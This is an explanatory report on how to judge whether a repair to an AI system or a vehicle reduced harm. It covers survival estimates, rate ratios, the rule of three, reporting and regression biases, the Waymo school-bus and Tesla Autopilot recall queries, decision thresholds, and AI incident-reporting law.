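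How broadly failure is defined can also affect comparisons between systems. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions. The strict definition includes only harmful answers, the medium adds answers that should have been refusals, and the broad adds gibberish. About 6% of the answers from one model, GPT-OSS, were gibberish, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse about 14% of the time. Switching from the strict to the medium definition therefore greatly raises Gemma's failure rate, while switching from medium to broad raises only GPT-OSS's.

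Repeated questions cause a related problem. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support system for users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Its 1,229 recorded sessions began with only 927 different questions, and users asked one of them 33 times. If the system handles that question badly, an analyst could count 33 failures or one. The researchers report counts with and without the repeats. Removing the repeats barely changed the order of the most common causes of failure but did change their shares.

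### Waiting longer

The share of repairs that have *ever* failed can only stay the same or rise as time passes. Suppose each repair has a 2% chance of failing every month until it does:

| Time since the repair | Share that have failed |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% |
| 6 months | 11% |
| 12 months | 22% |
| 24 months | 38% |

A company that followed its repairs for six months would seem more than three times as good as one that followed them for two years, even if their repairs were equally good. A single company's figure would also improve if it made many new repairs, because the new ones wouldn't have had time to fail.

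A simple remedy is to choose a period, such as a year, and count only repairs that are at least a year old, along with any failures in their first year. This discards the newer repairs. Kaplan-Meier estimation keeps them by working in steps. Suppose the company follows 40 repairs for six months and four fail. Sixteen of the remaining 36 are too recent to follow any further, and two of the other 20 fail in the next six months. So 90% of repairs survived the first half of the year, and 90% of those still being followed survived the second. The estimated share that survive the whole year is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. That makes the estimated failure rate 19%, compared with 15% if the six failures are simply divided by all 40 repairs.

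This method assumes that the newer repairs will hold up as well as the older ones did. If the company has since started to repair its vans more carefully, the 19% estimate is too high. Calendar time can also be a poor measure of how much chance a repair has had to fail. If a van has stayed in the garage for the year since its repair, the repair has hardly been tested.

### Counting use as well as events

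In the invented company's records, the rate of braking incidents fell from 10 per million miles before the fix to 3 per million after it. The *rate ratio*, the rate after the fix divided by the rate before it, is 0.3. Yet 12 of the 22 incidents (55%) happened after the fix, because the vans drove four times as far in that period. A critic could therefore truthfully say that most of the incidents came after the company claimed to have solved the problem.

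Four fifths of the miles came after the fix, so if the fix had made no difference, about 18 of the 22 incidents should have come after it too. The chance of seeing 12 or fewer would be about 0.6%, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

But with only 22 incidents, the size of the improvement is uncertain. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* (Wei, Wang and Yin, 2022) compares ways to calculate an interval for this kind of ratio. The simplest follows the same steps as the interval for a drug's PRR. It gives a standard error of the square root of (1/10 + 1/12), or about 0.428, and a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.69.

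An exact method, based on the ways the 22 incidents could have divided between the two periods, gives a wider interval of about 0.12 to 0.78. The fix may therefore have prevented as little as 22% of braking incidents per mile or as much as 88%. With so few events, the exact method is safer. In Wei and colleagues' simulations with 20 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true value at least 96% of the time, while the figure for the simple method fell as low as 87%.

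Both methods assume that the incidents are independent. If one faulty sensor caused five of the 12 later incidents in a single afternoon, the interval is too narrow.

The miles must also be comparable. Suppose the vans drove 1 million miles before the fix, all in cities, and then 1 million in cities and 3 million on motorways after it. If 10 of the 12 later incidents happened in cities, the city rate is still 10 per million, so the fix did not lower it. The overall rate fell 70% only because the vans added motorway miles, where incidents were rarer. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that evaluators have to define exposure from the start rather than adjust for it afterwards.

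The matching rule can bias the rate too. Suppose the fix does nothing, so there are 40 braking incidents in the 4 million miles after it. The company counted all 10 earlier incidents but counts only 16 of the 40 later ones, because it now uses the strict rule to decide which are repeats. The rate appears to fall from 10 per million miles to 4. Wei and colleagues describe the same bias in vaccine trials, where a test that misses more infections among vaccinated people makes the vaccine look more effective than it is.

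Using the same rule for both periods solves this problem. If the company finds 40% of the incidents in each period, it counts 4 in 1 million miles and 16 in 4 million, so the ratio of the two rates is correctly 1. But false matches don't cancel out. If the true rate per million miles falls from 10 to 3 and the rule adds 5 false matches per million miles in both periods, the observed rate falls from 15 to 8, which makes a 70% improvement look like 47%.

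### What zero events can show

A company may record no recurrences even though the true rate is above zero. The *rule of three* gives a quick estimate of how high the rate could be. If a harm doesn't occur in n independent uses, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3 ÷ n. For the dosing chatbot, zero bad answers in 30,000 conversations about children's doses would give an upper bound of 1 in 10,000.

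The three comes from a short calculation. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of no bad answers in 30,000 conversations would be (1 − 1/10,000) raised to the 30,000th power, which is about 5%. At any higher rate, that chance would be smaller. One bad answer in the 30,000 would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 6,300.

An upper bound on the new rate can't show that the fix worked unless we also know the earlier rate. If the old chatbot gave a bad answer once in 1,000 conversations, it would have given about 30 in 30,000, so a clean record over that many is very strong evidence of improvement. If it gave one in 100,000, there was a 74% chance of a clean record without any fix.

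In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strongly a clean test, meaning one with no harmful answers, supports the claim that a fix halved the rate of harmful answers. The example test has 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. If the old rate was 1 in 100, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the fix halved the rate as if it did nothing. If the old rate was 1 in 1,000, a clean result is only about 1.3 times as likely. To reach a factor of 10, the tester needs 458 clean answers in the first case, about 4,600 in the second, and about 46,000 if the old rate was 1 in 10,000.

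By the same calculation, one harmful answer in 520 can still be evidence for the fix. If the old rate was 1 in 100, an unrepaired model would have given about five harmful answers, so a single one favors the fix by a factor of about 7. The result shows that the failure is still possible, but it supports the claim that the failure has become rarer.

The rule of three also requires independent uses and a checker that recognises every bad answer. If a tester asks 300 questions 100 times each, and the chatbot always answers a given question in the same way, only 300 of the 30,000 uses count as separate tests. The upper bound is then 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000. If the uses are independent but the checker catches only a fifth of bad answers, the bound rises to 1 in 2,000.

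### More reports after a better repair

Most companies don't check every conversation, so they rely partly on people to report harm. The reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of events that people report. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 bad answers in a million conversations before a fix and 50 in a million after it. If users report 10% of the bad answers before the fix, the company receives 10 reports. If publicity raises that share to 20% after the fix, the company again receives 10 reports, even though the true rate has halved. If the share rises to 30%, the company receives 15 reports, and the fix appears to have made things worse.

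Dividing by the number of conversations doesn't help, because that number is the same in both periods. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes a similar bias in drug studies, where doctors who watch one group of patients more closely find more side effects in it. To avoid this bias, the developer could read a random sample of conversations from each period, whether or not anyone complained. For a harm this rare, the sample would have to be large, since 30,000 conversations from before the fix would contain only about three bad answers.

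### Repairs that follow a bad month

Companies often repair a product after an unusually bad period, and the next period is likely to be better even if the repair does nothing. This is *regression to the mean*. Suppose the chatbot gives an average of 10 dangerous answers a month, with only random variation. Each month has about a 5% chance of 16 or more, so a year has about a 45% chance of including at least one such month. If the developer installs a useless fix after a month with 16, the best forecast for the next month is still 10, which would make the fix seem to have prevented nearly 40% of the harm.

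Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, shows how large regression to the mean can be. Among health plan members with chronic illnesses, the most expensive fifth cost an average of roughly $20,000 to $27,000 each in one year, depending on the illness. The next year, the same people cost roughly $7,000 to $10,000. No programme to manage their illnesses was running, so a programme started between the two years could have been wrongly credited with the drop. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* notes that authorities usually install cameras at junctions with very high numbers of violations or crashes, and those numbers would probably have fallen anyway.

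Linden recommends a randomised control group where possible, or several measurements before the change instead of one. If the chatbot's developer had compared the month after the fix with the average for the previous year, including the bad month, the apparent improvement would have been only about 5%.

The AskALCF researchers tested a repair to their chatbot, which asked users too many clarifying questions. They changed its instructions and replayed 288 questions. They also ran the unchanged chatbot a second time as a check.

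| Replies with a clarifying question, out of 288 | First run, unchanged | Second run, unchanged | With the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| GPT-5.6 | 69 | 68 | 37 |

With Claude Opus 4.8, the new instructions appear to produce a 30% reduction compared with the first run and a 21% reduction compared with the second. More than a third of the apparent improvement over the first run therefore occurred without any repair. With GPT-5.6, the second run made almost no difference. The researchers warn that using the first run as the baseline would overstate the benefit if they had chosen cases because they went wrong in that run.

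The repair also made another failure more common. With Claude, the number of replies that should have included a question but didn't rose from 4 in the second run to 9. Counting only the original failure would have missed this increase.

### How well can anyone measure AI use?

People outside a company can rarely count the relevant conversations or miles. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and treats the increase as a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment. But if AI use grew by a factor of more than 2.4 from 2023 to 2025, incidents per use fell.

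Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the ratio of harm to use in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents. They combined four measures of harm: incidents in the AIID, lawsuits, and safety disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic. They measured use by combining the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, the number of ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models processed, and business spending on access to models. Harm grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%, so the ratio fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025.

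That is a much more encouraging result than the raw counts suggest, and it mostly survives changes to the data. When the researchers removed one or two measures at a time, the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception came from removing both the AIID incidents and the lawsuits. But the size of the fall varies a lot with the choice of measures:

| Measure of harm | Measure of use | Period | Change in the ratio |
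|---|---|---|---|
| All four combined | All five combined | 2023 to 2025 | Down 80% |
| AIID incidents | Business spending on models | 2023 to 2025 | Down 91% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending on models | 2023 to 2025 | Down 88% |
| OpenAI's moderation actions and reports | ChatGPT messages | 2024 to 2025 | Down 12.5% |

The last row covers just one year, but it is the only row that compares harm and use at the same company, and it shows by far the smallest improvement. The other denominators track opportunities for harm only loosely. Businesses may spend more because they choose more expensive models. Newer models also process a lot of extra text while reasoning, which increases measured use even if people ask the same number of questions.

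Trout and colleagues acknowledge that they have only three annual figures, that some of the 2023 data are missing, and that their measures of harm mix actual injuries with attempts that a company blocked. They suspect that the AIID misses a growing share of incidents, which would make the ratio fall even if AI were no safer. They conclude only that use is growing much faster than recorded incidents. Removing one measure at a time can't rule out a bias that affects most of the measures.

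A rate based on weak incident counts is unreliable even when the denominator is good. Abraham and colleagues had California's official figures for autonomous miles. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of AIID incidents was roughly flat while the number per million miles declined, but that decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The monthly AIID counts were also barely correlated (0.12) with the collisions that companies must report to the state.

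No official count of deepfake use exists, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, on eight popular deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. A star shows that someone was interested in a program, but one person may make a thousand fake videos with it and another none. The researchers say their results describe patterns of reporting relative to the availability of the tools, not the risk per use.

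## How do road-safety regulators judge whether a fix worked?

The delivery van company could count its own incidents and miles, but a regulator has to judge another organisation's repair, often with figures that only that organisation can supply. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does this for cars.

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and repair it free of charge. This is called a *recall*, even if the company fixes the cars remotely with a software update. If NHTSA later doubts that the remedy was adequate, it can open an investigation called a *recall query*. Opening a query doesn't mean the agency has found that the remedy failed, but it can lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall.

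### One news report, then 19 videos

On 22 September 2025, a robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped at a school bus in Atlanta that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October because of a single media report, with no crash or injury on record. It reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

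Bus drivers in Austin, Texas, had reported nothing, but the news from Atlanta prompted the school district to review its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, the district listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). The videos were recorded between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

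### The fix came before the recall

Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of its cars in mid-September. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus might drive on because its software determined that the car was blocking the bus.

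This explanation covers only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by the same date, so at least seven either had another cause or remained unexplained. Waymo's engineers also found the fault while studying an increase in such events, which suggests that its cars had sometimes passed stopped school buses before the increase. Even a perfect repair of this fault could therefore leave some violations.

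Waymo sent the update to its cars gradually, from 5 to 17 November, and filed the recall on 10 December. Which violations came "after the fix" depends on the date used:

| Date | What happened | Austin violations before that date | First violation after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Waymo assured the district that updates were in place | 14 | Within days |
| 17 November | Waymo finished updating its cars | 19 | 1 December |
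| 10 December | Waymo filed the recall | 20 | 11 December |

The district was right to complain that five violations had followed Waymo's assurance, but those violations are weak evidence that the update failed, because the cars involved might not have received it yet. Waymo attributes a violation on 14 November to the original fault. Either that car had not yet received the update or the update didn't work on it, and the car's software version would show which.

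Using the recall date causes the opposite mistake. It would put the 1 December violation before the fix, although every affected car had received the update two weeks earlier. A district official concluded from that violation that the changes had not solved the problem, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. But when Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said it believed the updates were sufficient and refused the district's request to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

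### Same result, different cause

The violation of 1 December brought Austin's total to 20, the figure in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Particle's *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* lists four more, on 11, 12 and 19 December and 12 January. These bring the total to 24, which matches School Transportation News's figure for mid-January, though Education Week (2026) gives 23 for the same month. Other violations followed on 14 January and 25 March. Austin therefore had at least seven violations after Waymo had updated all the affected cars.

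The best-documented of these is the one on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, is still looking into it. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who helps the cars in unclear situations, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the stopped bus.

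Whether the recalled defect recurred that morning depends on whether it is defined by the behavior or the cause given in Waymo's recall report. The report describes the behavior as cars stopping for a school bus and then proceeding too early, which is what happened. But it gives the cause as the software trying to avoid blocking the bus, and in January the immediate cause seems to have been a human mistake. If the missing safeguard is a rule that a car must wait for the stop arm whatever a remote assistant answers, that rule would have prevented both failures.

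### What "a majority" establishes

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026. In its opening document, the agency cites "a large number of reported incidents" and says "a majority" occurred after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

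The query covers 2,895 vehicles, while the recall covered 3,067. For the recall, Waymo counted every vehicle capable of driverless operation that had run the faulty software, which was easy because it owns them all. The most likely reason for the difference is that about 170 of those vehicles had left service by November 2026. The 2,895 vehicles are probably not Waymo's whole fleet, because a June 2026 recall covered 3,871 vehicles with the same generation of software. Neither number measures how often the cars passed buses.

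If NHTSA dated the incidents correctly, its statement establishes that the behaviour continued after the update. It doesn't establish that the update made no difference, because much more time had passed since the update than between the start of the school year and the update. Allowing for holidays, there were about 13 school weeks from 19 August to 17 November 2025, and about 35 from then until the query opened. Suppose NHTSA had identified 20 incidents from the first period. Two very different totals for the second would both be a majority:

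| Incidents before | Incidents after | Share after | Rate per school week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 51% | Down 61% |
| 20 | 100 | 83% | Up 86% |

The Austin school district's own figures suggest a decline. It recorded 19 violations in the 13 school weeks before 17 November and at least seven in the roughly 15 school weeks from then to the end of March. If there were no others, the weekly rate fell by about two thirds, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. But February and March may include violations that never reached the news.

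These figures also imply that NHTSA knows of incidents the public doesn't. If it counted all 19 of Austin's early violations, it must have identified at least 20 after the update, and Austin's known dates account for only seven of those. The rest may have happened in other cities or come from Waymo's own records.

The agency may also have counted incidents that the remedy was never meant to prevent. In its December 2025 information request to Waymo, NHTSA (2025) defined the behaviour under investigation as passing a school bus that was preparing to load or unload, doing so or finishing, or that had its stop arm out for any reason. A car that never slowed down would fit that definition but not Waymo's description of the defect. If the query uses the same definition, "a majority" refers to incidents in which a car passed a school bus, whether or not the fault that Waymo repaired caused them.

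Several missing facts would show whether the rate fell and why:

- **The total.** NHTSA's document treats the total and the number of incidents reported by Waymo as confidential. It does list eight citations from Austin, far fewer than the district's 19, and the reason for the difference is unclear.
- **Encounters with school buses.** The best measure of exposure is how often the cars met a stopped bus on a school day. NHTSA asked for this number for every vehicle.
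- **Fleet size.** A larger fleet meets more buses. Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles by the end of November 2026, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, but the increase over the year is useful only with a breakdown by month and city.
- **Camera coverage.** Austin has had cameras on all its buses since 2016, as NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports. A city with few cameras would miss most violations, and one that installed them after the update would probably record more.
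- **Software versions.** NHTSA asked which version each car was running at the time of each incident. Without that, nobody can tell a failure of the November update from a fault that a later update introduced.

NHTSA's request required Waymo to count every complaint, citation and field report separately, even if several concerned one incident. Waymo also had to give the time and location of each incident, which NHTSA can use to combine duplicate reports. The request covered incidents only up to 3 December 2025, about two weeks after the update, so the agency must have obtained most of its later evidence in other ways.

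### No citations since March

Waymo replied to the query that it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has "received no citations since March". The NTSB added a violation in Austin on 25 March 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Waymo's statement can still be accurate if "since March" means from April onward, or if that violation did not lead to a citation.

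The summer holidays take up about a third of the time between the end of March and Waymo's reply in November, leaving roughly 20 school weeks. In that time, the district would have recorded about 30 violations at Austin's original rate of 1.5 a week, or about nine at the lower winter rate. The holidays alone therefore don't explain why there were no citations.

Gaps in enforcement are harder to rule out as a reason for the lack of citations. In Austin, violations led to citations at least until January, by which time Waymo had paid about $7,200 in fines, or 24 tickets at $300 each. If the district kept reviewing its videos the same way, the lack of citations is good evidence of improvement there. It is weak evidence in cities where buses have no cameras or officials don't issue tickets. Waymo found the first known case of the fault, a car that passed a bus on 22 September 2025, through its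 own monitoring, without a citation. A count of the incidents Waymo has found this way since March would be much more informative than the lack of citations.

Waymo's reply also does little to defend the November update. Its cars may have behaved better since March because of later software, in which case the update could still have been inadequate. If there were no *incidents* after March, all the incidents since the update happened in about 15 school weeks, only slightly longer than the period before the update. In the example with 20 incidents before the update and 21 after, the weekly rate would then have fallen by only 9%, instead of 61%. A larger fleet could partly explain why the rate fell so little, but a better record since March still makes the November update seem less effective.

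Comparisons with human drivers don't show whether a fix worked. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, and Austin mailed more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds in the first months of the school year. Waymo's cars may illegally pass buses less often per mile than people do, but that could have been true both before and after the update even if the update achieved nothing.

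### A fix that drivers could turn off

NHTSA's query into Tesla's Autopilot concerns a different kind of remedy. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but a driver has to supervise it constantly. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model equipped with it because Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla disputed NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings and alerts, Electrek (2024) reports. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation because of the recall and opened query RQ24009 into whether the remedy worked.

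The agency had identified 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy installed:

| What happened | Crashes | Link to the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The car hit something that an alert driver would have had time to avoid | 9 | Strong, because the remedy was meant to keep drivers alert |
| The car lost grip on a slippery road | 6 | Weaker, because the road and the car's handling may explain the crash |
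| The driver accidentally cancelled the steering while cruise control stayed on | 5 | Strong, if a clearer alert would have warned the driver |

As with Waymo, a crash count without the miles driven can't show whether crashes became rarer. But NHTSA staff also directly compared cars with and without the remedy, with the camera that watches the driver covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. This test covered only one part of the remedy, and other parts could have helped.

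The remedy's design was another reason for doubt. One new feature slowed the car more noticeably to alert drivers that Autopilot had disengaged, but drivers had to turn it on themselves. Fortune (2024) reports that investigators asked how many had done so. Another change let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of a stalk, meant to reduce confusion about whether it was steering. IoT World Today reports that this was not the default setting on cars that received the remedy as an update, and that drivers could easily turn it off again.

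It is therefore hard to determine when Tesla's fix took effect. Installing Waymo's update changed what the car did, but a Tesla could have the new software while its driver had never turned on part of the remedy. Even with everything turned on, the remedy worked only if the driver paid more attention. An analyst would have to compare crashes among drivers who used the new features with crashes among those who didn't. Even that comparison could mislead, because careful drivers may be more likely to turn safety features on.

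Tesla also changed the remedy later, adjusting how sensitively the software checked drivers' attention just after they engaged Autopilot, and it released separate updates, including one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads. Fewer crashes after those updates would not show that the original remedy had worked. Waymo's later software creates the same problem, but Waymo can at least tell which software each of its cars was running on a given day without asking what a driver had chosen.

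The current status of the Tesla query is unclear. In its 2024 documents, NHTSA explained why it doubted the remedy but reached no conclusion about whether it was adequate.

### Opening an inquiry and reaching a finding

These cases suggest that NHTSA needs little evidence to open an investigation. One news report was enough for the first Waymo investigation, because the risk to children was plausible and millions of miles of driving made further incidents likely. NHTSA had more evidence for the two recall queries. Both followed repeated incidents after the remedy, and the Tesla query also drew on the agency's own tests and doubts about the design. NHTSA did not have to show before opening either query that the incident rate had failed to fall, or that the later incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones. The Waymo query is partly meant to establish the cause.

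Regulators seem to need an explanation of the incidents, as well as a count, to make a finding. The information NHTSA demanded from Waymo includes the cause of each incident, video, the software version, every relevant change to the system and the company's own test results. When the agency closed its original Autopilot investigation, it concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient "in certain circumstances" for a system that needs constant supervision. That conclusion was about whether the design was adequate and didn't depend on a particular crash rate.

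By that standard, Waymo's remedy could prevent two thirds of violations and still be inadequate if updated cars drove on because their software determined that they were blocking the bus. If mistakes by remote assistants caused all the later incidents, NHTSA might instead conclude that the remedy had fixed the original fault but that Waymo had a second problem to repair.

Either conclusion could lead to another recall, so a list of recalls can't show how often remedies fail, just as the number of CVE entries can't show how often security patches do. In June 2026, Waymo began updating its cars because they might enter closed freeway construction zones, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). In November it recalled its whole driverless fleet, partly because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes, as Rivers reports.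 The June update may have failed, or the later recall may concern a kind of closure the update wasn't meant to cover. To find out, an investigator would need to know when each incident happened, which software version the car was running and why it didn't recognise the closure.

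## How much evidence should each decision require?

NHTSA can open an investigation over a single news report because an unnecessary inquiry does much less harm than an overlooked danger to children. An unnecessary recall does more harm, so the agency needs better evidence before it demands one. People deciding how to respond to a possible recurrence of an AI harm face the same trade-off, and they can use simple arithmetic to work out how sure they need to be.

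### The cost of being wrong

Suppose a developer receives a complaint that may describe a recurrence. If it acts and the event is unrelated, it has made a false match, at a cost of C_false. If it does nothing and the event is a recurrence, it has missed a match, at a cost of C_missed. Let p be the probability that the event is a recurrence. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C_false and doing nothing costs p × C_missed, so acting is cheaper when:

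p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed)

If missing a recurrence is nine times as bad as investigating a false match, the developer should investigate when the probability of a recurrence is above 10%. At exactly 10%, an average of nine in ten investigations would be wasted and one would find a recurrence, so investigating and not investigating are equally bad. Because only the ratio matters, the developer can decide how many wasted investigations it would accept to avoid missing one recurrence without putting a price on a child's illness.

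The ratio depends on the decision. These are invented figures for the dosing chatbot:

| Decision | Cost of a false match | Cost of a missed match | Ratio | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen the investigation | Engineers waste a few days | A known failure goes on hurting people | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Pause answers about children's doses | Parents lose some useful advice | More children get dangerous doses | 1 to 4 | 20% |
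| Pause the whole chatbot | Everyone loses the service | More children get dangerous doses | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| Declare that the fix failed | The developer may scrap a fix that works | A weak fix stays in place, and other companies may copy it | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Other people could reasonably choose different ratios, but a single threshold seems unlikely to suit every row. A developer that always waited for 80% would ignore most early warnings, while one that always acted at 10% would keep shutting down its product and scrapping good fixes.

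The last threshold is high partly because the developer has already taken the less drastic step of pausing answers about children's doses, so waiting another week for better evidence endangers few children. Without the pause, the harm from a missed match might be 6 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to 40%.

A company that considers only its own costs may wait too long. If lost sales make the narrower pause cost it 3, and it bears only 2 of the cost of a missed match, it will wait until the probability reaches 60% instead of 20%. That is a good reason for regulators to set the thresholds for severe harms. If an engineer can find the conversation in the logs in 10 minutes, the developer should read it before making any expensive decision.

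A published recurrence rate that is too high could turn people away from a useful product, and one that is too low could leave a weak fix in place. No threshold for counting individual incidents as recurrences avoids both errors. Suppose a company has 50 later incidents, of which 10 each have a 60% chance of being recurrences and 40 each have a 15% chance. The best estimate of the number of recurrences is 10 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.15, or 12. Counting every incident above 10% gives 50, and counting only those above 80% gives none.

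The company should therefore add up the probabilities and publish a range around the total. This works only if the probabilities are realistic, which the company can check by fully investigating a random sample. In that sample, about 60% of the incidents it rated at 60% should turn out to be recurrences.

### What the law requires

Laws on AI incidents set standards of evidence too, but mostly for whether a company has to report an incident at all:

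| Rule | What triggers a report | Must the company say whether it is a repeat? | Must it say whether an earlier fix failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A reasonable likelihood that a high-risk system caused a serious incident | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Discovery of a "critical safety incident" | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A reasonable belief that such an incident occurred | No | No |
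| EU medical device incident form | A serious incident | Yes, by counting similar incidents | No |
| EU medical device trend reporting | A statistically significant increase | Indirectly, through the rate | No |

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires less evidence for more serious harms, in line with the cost rule. Companies normally have up to 15 days to report after learning of a serious incident. If someone has died, they must report as soon as they suspect the system was responsible, and within 10 days. For serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. But the suspicion is about whether the AI system caused the harm, not whether the harm had happened before.

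California requires even less detail. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reports have four items: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists the same four for the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. They can mention a failed fix in the description but don't have to. Both states will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, so outsiders probably can't match one incident with another.

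EU rules for medical devices come closer to covering recurrence. In its final report on an incident, a manufacturer must give the number of similar incidents and the number of devices on the market, for the year of the incident and the three years before it. The European Commission's *Manufacturer Incident Report (MIR)* also requires the manufacturer to state how it identified similar incidents. It can match them by a code for the device's problem, which is close to a visible result, or by a code for what investigators found, which is closer to a mechanism. The Commission's *Questions and Answers document* (2020) explains that authorities divide the number of similar incidents by the number of devices to estimate how likely the problem is.

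Yearly totals can hide whether a fix worked. If a manufacturer repairs a device in April, that year's total combines incidents from before and after the repair.

Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents or expected side effects if it could significantly affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks. They must choose the statistical method and observation period in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient method later.

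A test for an increase can miss a weak fix. Suppose the dosing chatbot gave 5 bad answers per 100,000 conversations before its fix, and the developer expected the fix to cut that to 1. After the fix, it gives 9 bad answers in 300,000 conversations. That is not an increase, because the old rate would have produced about 15. But the expected new rate would have produced about 3, with about a 0.4% chance of 9 or more. A trend rule could catch this failure only if the developer had reset the baseline after the fix.

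The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) shares much of its wording with the device form but omits the section on similar incidents. It also omits the questions about whether the manufacturer has confirmed the root cause and when it will carry out corrective actions. The draft includes the incident dates, software version and actions taken, so an analyst with two reports about one system could piece together part of the history. Adding the missing section would be an easy improvement, especially as the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early detection of harmful patterns as one aim of reporting.

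Article 73 helps preserve evidence. A company investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The draft guidance applies this rule to software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. An authority that receives such a notice learns roughly when the fix took place and can ask for a copy of the old version.

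Even good forms can't reveal a repeat if the two events go to different authorities, or if only one is reportable. Makers of AI medical devices report injuries under the device rules and report only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. Those who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice describe the chain of events, root cause and corrective actions, and send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These updates might expose a fix that fails quickly, but probably not one that fails a year after the case closes.

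Amendments in July 2026 may bring more of the reports together, because they put the EU's AI Office in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). But they also delay the main duties for many high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), so authorities may receive few reports about those systems before then. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If a company has to report the first event but not its repeat, the official record will make it look as if the fix worked.

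### Proposals for better reporting

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine industries and identifies seven choices that designers of such a system have to make. Several affect what an analyst could learn about recurrence, including whether to accept reports of near misses. If a pharmacist catches a bad dose before a child takes it, the failure has still recurred despite the fix, but a system that accepts only reports of injuries will have no record of it.

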